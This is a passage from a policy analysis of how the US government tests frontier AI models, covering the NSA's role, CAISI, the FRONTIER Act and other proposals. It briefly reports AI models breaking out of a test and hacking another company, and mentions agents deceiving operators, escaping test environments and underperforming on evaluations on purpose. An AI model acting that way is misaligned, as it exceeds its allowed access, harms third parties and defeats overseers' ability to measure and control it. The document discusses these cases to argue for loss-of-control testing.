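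Commerce's warning that companies would stay away has not come true so far. The largest developers commented on the draft and came to the meetings. But they did so weeks after the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so their participation is weak evidence of how willing they would be without that threat.

### What the NSA can test

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones, so it knows how attacks succeed or fail against real defenses. CAISI's published test of Kimi K3 used a simulated network with no defenders. The NSA could check whether a model can get past defenses that a government or company actually uses, or find flaws that the agency has kept secret. Secret flaws make particularly good tests because they cannot have been described in the model's training data.

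Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model on the defenses of US military networks, and judging how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One, citing that report, described the work as experimental. The work is partly a test and partly preparation for using the model. The two are hard to separate because an agency that measures how well a model can break into an enemy's network also learns how to break into it.

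Under this arrangement, an agency that depends on a company's service can also lose access to a model in the middle of a test because of a dispute it has no part in. When the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

A cyber benchmark also misses most of the other ways a model might be dangerous. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but was poor at hacking, would fall below the threshold and outside the program. Uren argues that the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not own it, because biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's specialty. Hacking ability also has little to do with everyday harms to consumers, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

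A less obvious gap is that the order does not call for tests for loss of control. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models. A capability benchmark can show whether a model is able to break into a company, but not whether it would do so unasked. To learn that, testers have to watch how the model behaves when it has a chance to exceed its instructions.

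### The Defense Department as tester and customer

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also helps test AI systems that the armed forces plan to adopt. These tests mainly measure how reliably a system does a military job, so they would reveal little about what a criminal could do with the same company's public model.

On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is mostly about adopting AI. It directs defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as the Congressional Research Service reports. The agencies must also make sure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, and avoid depending on a single supplier.

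The memorandum also directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with the Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence to help companies secure their data centers and AI technology. This help could include joint testing, but its purpose would be to keep models from being stolen, while testing under Executive Order 14409 is meant to protect people from harm the models could cause.

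Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supported giving the agencies early access. He said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026)). His argument for access is persuasive, because foreign agencies will use such models as soon as they can get them. But the NSA could have access without also deciding which models the government should test, and Himes thought the Commerce Department should have a role too.

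The wish for access could distort the testing. An agency that wants every model has a reason to set the threshold low, since the government can ask to see any covered model early. And if a test finds a serious flaw in common software, the NSA may want to keep the flaw for spying, even though the software's users need a patch. The order partly addresses this concern by creating a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, but it does not require the NSA to report every flaw that a test uncovers.

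The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the conflict of interest. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, but the dispute was still going on in late August. Because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, Anthropic would be giving its most valuable unreleased product to part of the organization it was suing. The NSA has kept working with the company through exceptions, which suggests that both sides value cooperation. Still, a company that believes its tester also wants its safeguards loosened may be slow to share what it knows about the safeguards' weak points.

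### Secrecy and outside checks

The new system soon affected what CAISI could publish. In June, officials including Cairncross told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The Journal's sources also said some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing (Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on July 8, so the pause either lasted about a month or did not apply to Chinese models. In either case, White House officials were able to stop a civilian agency from publishing without any public explanation.

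There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to score well on it, or to score badly on purpose, and attackers would learn which techniques the agency takes seriously. These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the rules for handling a company's model or choosing trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, in a post quoted by Forlini. A Semafor columnist was less alarmed, suggesting that the government had not yet developed enough of a testing method to have much to hide.

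The choice of partners could matter commercially and politically. A bank with early access to a strong model can repair its systems before a rival can. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other's. Nobody has reported this happening, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it under unpublished criteria. In September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

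The Federation of American Scientists proposes changes that would keep the benchmark classified. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organization performs. Research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute would serve as outside assessors, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The government already checks cloud computing services in a similar way. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, but these centers have secure facilities and staff who know the field.

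Such assessors would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but they would be a weaker check on the NSA's own interests because the Defense Department funds them. Publishing the partner criteria has no comparable drawback, and it would not require a new law or the release of any classified test.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a broader role in AI policy when he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

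According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force will commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The NSA's benchmark does not cover biosecurity or model control. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. These warnings could reveal failures that pre-release tests missed.

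The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. Clayton and Cairncross will also run a working group on an accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". The task force therefore has much the same weakness as CAISI, because it depends on companies' cooperation, but it has far better access to the president.

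Clayton's appointment partly revives the proposal that Commerce fought in May, because the director of national intelligence now coordinates AI policy. But the task force is not the evaluation center that Cairncross's office proposed, and Executive Order 14409 still leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA's director. Companies will also send their incident reports to a system run by a senior official of the department that Anthropic has sued.

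## What Congress, AI companies and think tanks propose

Most of the recent proposals in Congress would leave the Commerce Department in charge of overseeing frontier models. They differ on whether CAISI should stay inside NIST and how much of the testing private firms should do. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (September 2026) describes how frontier AI is exposing the limits of current tests and of the way the United States governs new risks, which is the problem these proposals are meant to solve.

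Two earlier bills on AI evaluation and safety did not become law. One, which the House Science Committee approved in 2024, would have established in law a center for AI research and evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The other, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created a safety review office under a new under secretary of commerce.

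### How the House bills relate

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. One of its many provisions would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats found the override too broad, and Transformer reports that this left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

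The sponsors then moved parts of the draft into separate bills. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on June 18, would write CAISI into law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, would set rules for developers and the private firms that check them.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
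|---|---|---|---|
| Federal office | CAISI, in Commerce but outside NIST | CAISI, inside NIST | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who examines American models | CAISI and licensed private auditors | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | Licensed private verifiers |
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None |
| Progress | Published as a draft | Approved by committee in June | Referred to two committees in July |

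*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the act never mentions CAISI. If Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department would have a regulator without its own testers, alongside a testing center that couldn't regulate.

The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the CAISI bill (*Full Committee Markup*). The FRONTIER Act was still pending in September (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)), although Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of its sponsors, had pushed for a committee vote that month (Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Neither bill had become law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and both face the same January deadline as the Risk Evaluation and ATOMIC Acts.

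The sponsors can reintroduce the bills. The CAISI bill would probably be easier to pass, given the unanimous vote. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. This is a narrower version of the provision that led to the draft's failure. Either bill would also need the president's signature, and Axios reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

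### Keeping CAISI at NIST

As introduced, the AI Security and Innovation Act would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep its testing voluntary. The director could agree with companies on classified and unclassified tests covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This would let CAISI take part in classified work that the NSA and the Energy Department have done since 2024. The director would have to consult the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, but none would have a veto.

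The bill would also include CAISI's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The director could choose to publish evaluations, which might have complicated the White House's attempt to pause CAISI's reports in June. However, the Commerce Department would still appoint the director.

The bill's confidentiality rules, however, would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gave CAISI as a basis for regulating the company's related activities. This would make volunteering safer for companies. But if CAISI found that an unreleased model could write working attacks on power stations, the company could argue that the Commerce Department may not use that finding to restrict the model. The bill does not settle whether a test result counts as information that the company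 provided.

The $20 million is an authorization, which permits spending but does not provide the money. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, it would pay for about 57 people and leave nothing for computing. It is also less than the $27 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027. Some lawmakers wanted to add more, according to Transformer, but a procedural rule kept the bill within a ceiling set by House appropriators. The committee put off the funding question, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its chairman, Brian Babin, said adequate funding was important and that he wanted to keep discussing it (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

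To help with hiring, the bill would let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns. The whole section would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it. Before approving the bill, the committee adopted a revised text from Obernolte and several amendments (House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*).

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, have a bill that would write CAISI into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, also calls for a statute, along with more money and "interagency levers" for CAISI. The institute argues that only the federal government can fully assess AI systems for abilities that matter to national security. It also wants to protect CAISI's mission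 from political turnover because it fears that a later administration would impose diversity programs on the center. Transformer also wants a statute to protect the center from politics, but its examples of interference come from the Trump White House.

### Moving CAISI out of NIST but not out of Commerce

The Great American AI Act draft would have the Commerce Secretary establish CAISI as a center that works with NIST's laboratories. Transformer interprets this as moving CAISI out of NIST. At IFP's cost per employee, the draft's $100 million a year would pay for about 285 technical employees, again with nothing left for computing. That amount would also put CAISI's budget slightly above the UK institute's.

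CAISI would also gain some of a regulator's duties. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to its director, who would license and oversee private auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The auditors would send their findings to CAISI, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Large developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

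These duties could make the voluntary tests harder. A company may be less willing to give an unreleased model with reduced safeguards to an office that also polices its compliance, even if that office has much more money and influence.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is more cautious about moving the center. Under the act, the Commerce Secretary "may" study whether to transfer it to another Commerce agency or make it an agency of its own, so a secretary who did not want the move could skip the study.

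The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* would keep CAISI and create a laboratory alongside it. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory as a federally funded research and development center, which an outside contractor runs for the government, as the California Institute of Technology does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. CAISI would help oversee the laboratory, whose staff would test models and study how to make the tests predict real-world behavior better.

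The federation's main reason is pay. New PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers often earn five times the cap. A contractor can pay more and hire faster. A small version of the laboratory, with dozens of researchers, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

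Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, so the laboratory could not help with the next few generations of models. Unlike CAISI in June 2026, though, it would have the duty of determining whether a model's capabilities might warrant export controls, which would connect the testers to a power the Commerce Department already has.

### Licensing private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire private firms, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, instead of providing for routine government testing. The new under secretary would license and supervise these firms. The requirement would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, over the past three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

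A verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the foreseeable danger of the model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The verifier would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the planned fixes are enough.

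If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days after a preliminary determination, or for renewable 90-day periods after a full written finding. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. The bill would therefore give the Commerce Department the emergency power to stop a model but leave testing to private firms.

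Five Democratic senators had asked for that kind of clarity on August 3, when they wrote to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. They asked which agencies evaluate models, who decides to restrict one and how a company can appeal. In the letter, published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), they called for a public framework written into law but did not favor any agency. The seven offices whose roles they wanted explained included CAISI and the NSA but not the Energy Department.

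The senators argued that sudden suspensions would drive customers to Chinese models. Their evidence included the share price of a Chinese AI lab, which roughly doubled after the government's action against Anthropic in June. The increase reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show whether customers switched.

The FRONTIER Act would take a while to work. If a version became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first verifier received its license on October 1, the largest developers would have until October 1, 2028, to hire one. The bill does not require a verifier to approve a model before its release. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds, but only Congress could lower them to cover a dangerous model that cost little to train.

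The LessWrong post notes that the bill gives the new office no appropriation or special hiring authority, and only a narrow power to charge fees. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need.

Verifiers would have a conflict of interest, since each company would choose the firm that judges it and a strict firm could lose the client. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to prove they are independent of the AI industry, and would put a verifier's license at risk if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected. But it would also shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove another reason to be strict.

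The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the bill, arguing that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. The foundation would give the government a small role, with the Commerce Department setting the licensing criteria and stepping in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which also supports the bill, wants verifiers to compete in a market. Neither argument fully covers nuclear or advanced cyber testing, where the shortage is of people with security clearances.

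### Dividing the work by type of risk

Sen. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead the committee when Democrats take control in January. In October 2026 she published a six-point framework under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The framework contains no legislative text, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that its enforcement is still undecided.

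A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups might be able to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. This division resembles the Biden-era one, except that companies could no longer refuse testing. It would also include tests for loss of control, which Executive Order 14409 does not call for.

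Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made a similar request to the White House a week later. In a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked that CAISI get enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with help from outside groups.

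Such a division assigns testers to the areas they know, but a real incident can fall into more than one area. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company, which was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. Someone would still have to combine the testers' results and decide what they meant for a release. Cantwell's framework gives NIST responsibility for standards, which doesn't necessarily include making that final decision.

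Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was working on a bill without Cantwell. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted a role for "independent judges", which sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act.

### What AI companies have asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a testing role for the Commerce Department in their March 2025 responses to the White House's request for ideas on AI policy. OpenAI proposed that the department oversee a single "front door" to the government for AI companies, perhaps by reworking the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute and build on its agreements with companies. OpenAI has also called for more money and support for CAISI. Both companies have an interest in this arrangement, since a single civilian office without enforcement powers is easier to deal with than several agencies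 or a regulator.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary's order would take effect at once and the company would have to challenge it. This difference could matter greatly if a model were already helping someone carry out an attack. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

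Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed testing agreements with CAISI. Google and Microsoft also took part in talks on the framework that gives the NSA the central role, as did Meta, with which CAISI had announced no agreement by May. Signing an agreement or joining the talks does not show which agency, if either, a company wants to lead testing.

### Whether CAISI should leave Commerce

In preliminary House Science Committee discussions, some lawmakers considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, two unnamed sources told Transformer. The Risk Evaluation Act would instead give the Energy Department its own testing program.

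The best argument for moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department is that the department exists to promote economic growth. It helps American companies sell AI abroad, so it has a reason to play down findings that could hurt those sales. The laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would have the same problem, since it would both support export promotion and help decide which models need export controls.

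But the other departments also have conflicts of interest. The Energy Department depends on AI companies for the Genesis Mission, and the Defense Department wants to use the models it would be testing. The Commerce Department's growth mission also didn't stop it from imposing export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The White House drove that decision, but it would also oversee any department that took over the testing.

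The case for leaving CAISI where it is rests on its staff and on companies' trust in it. The staffing argument has weakened. Besides Fall, the center has lost Paul Christiano, its best-known researcher, according to the LessWrong post. A move could cause more departures, but CAISI already has to rebuild its staff and could do some of the hiring in a new department.

The evidence that companies trust the office is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements two years before the government forced a model offline, and companies would be unlikely to supply versions with safeguards removed to an office they expected to leak or misuse them. A department that took over the testing might have to renegotiate those agreements, and companies might offer less to a department that buys their products or is fighting them in court.

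Moving CAISI would therefore risk a working relationship and replace one conflict of interest with another. If the worry is that the Commerce Department would bury bad results, Congress could address it more directly by requiring CAISI to report every serious finding to the relevant committees, whichever agency houses it.
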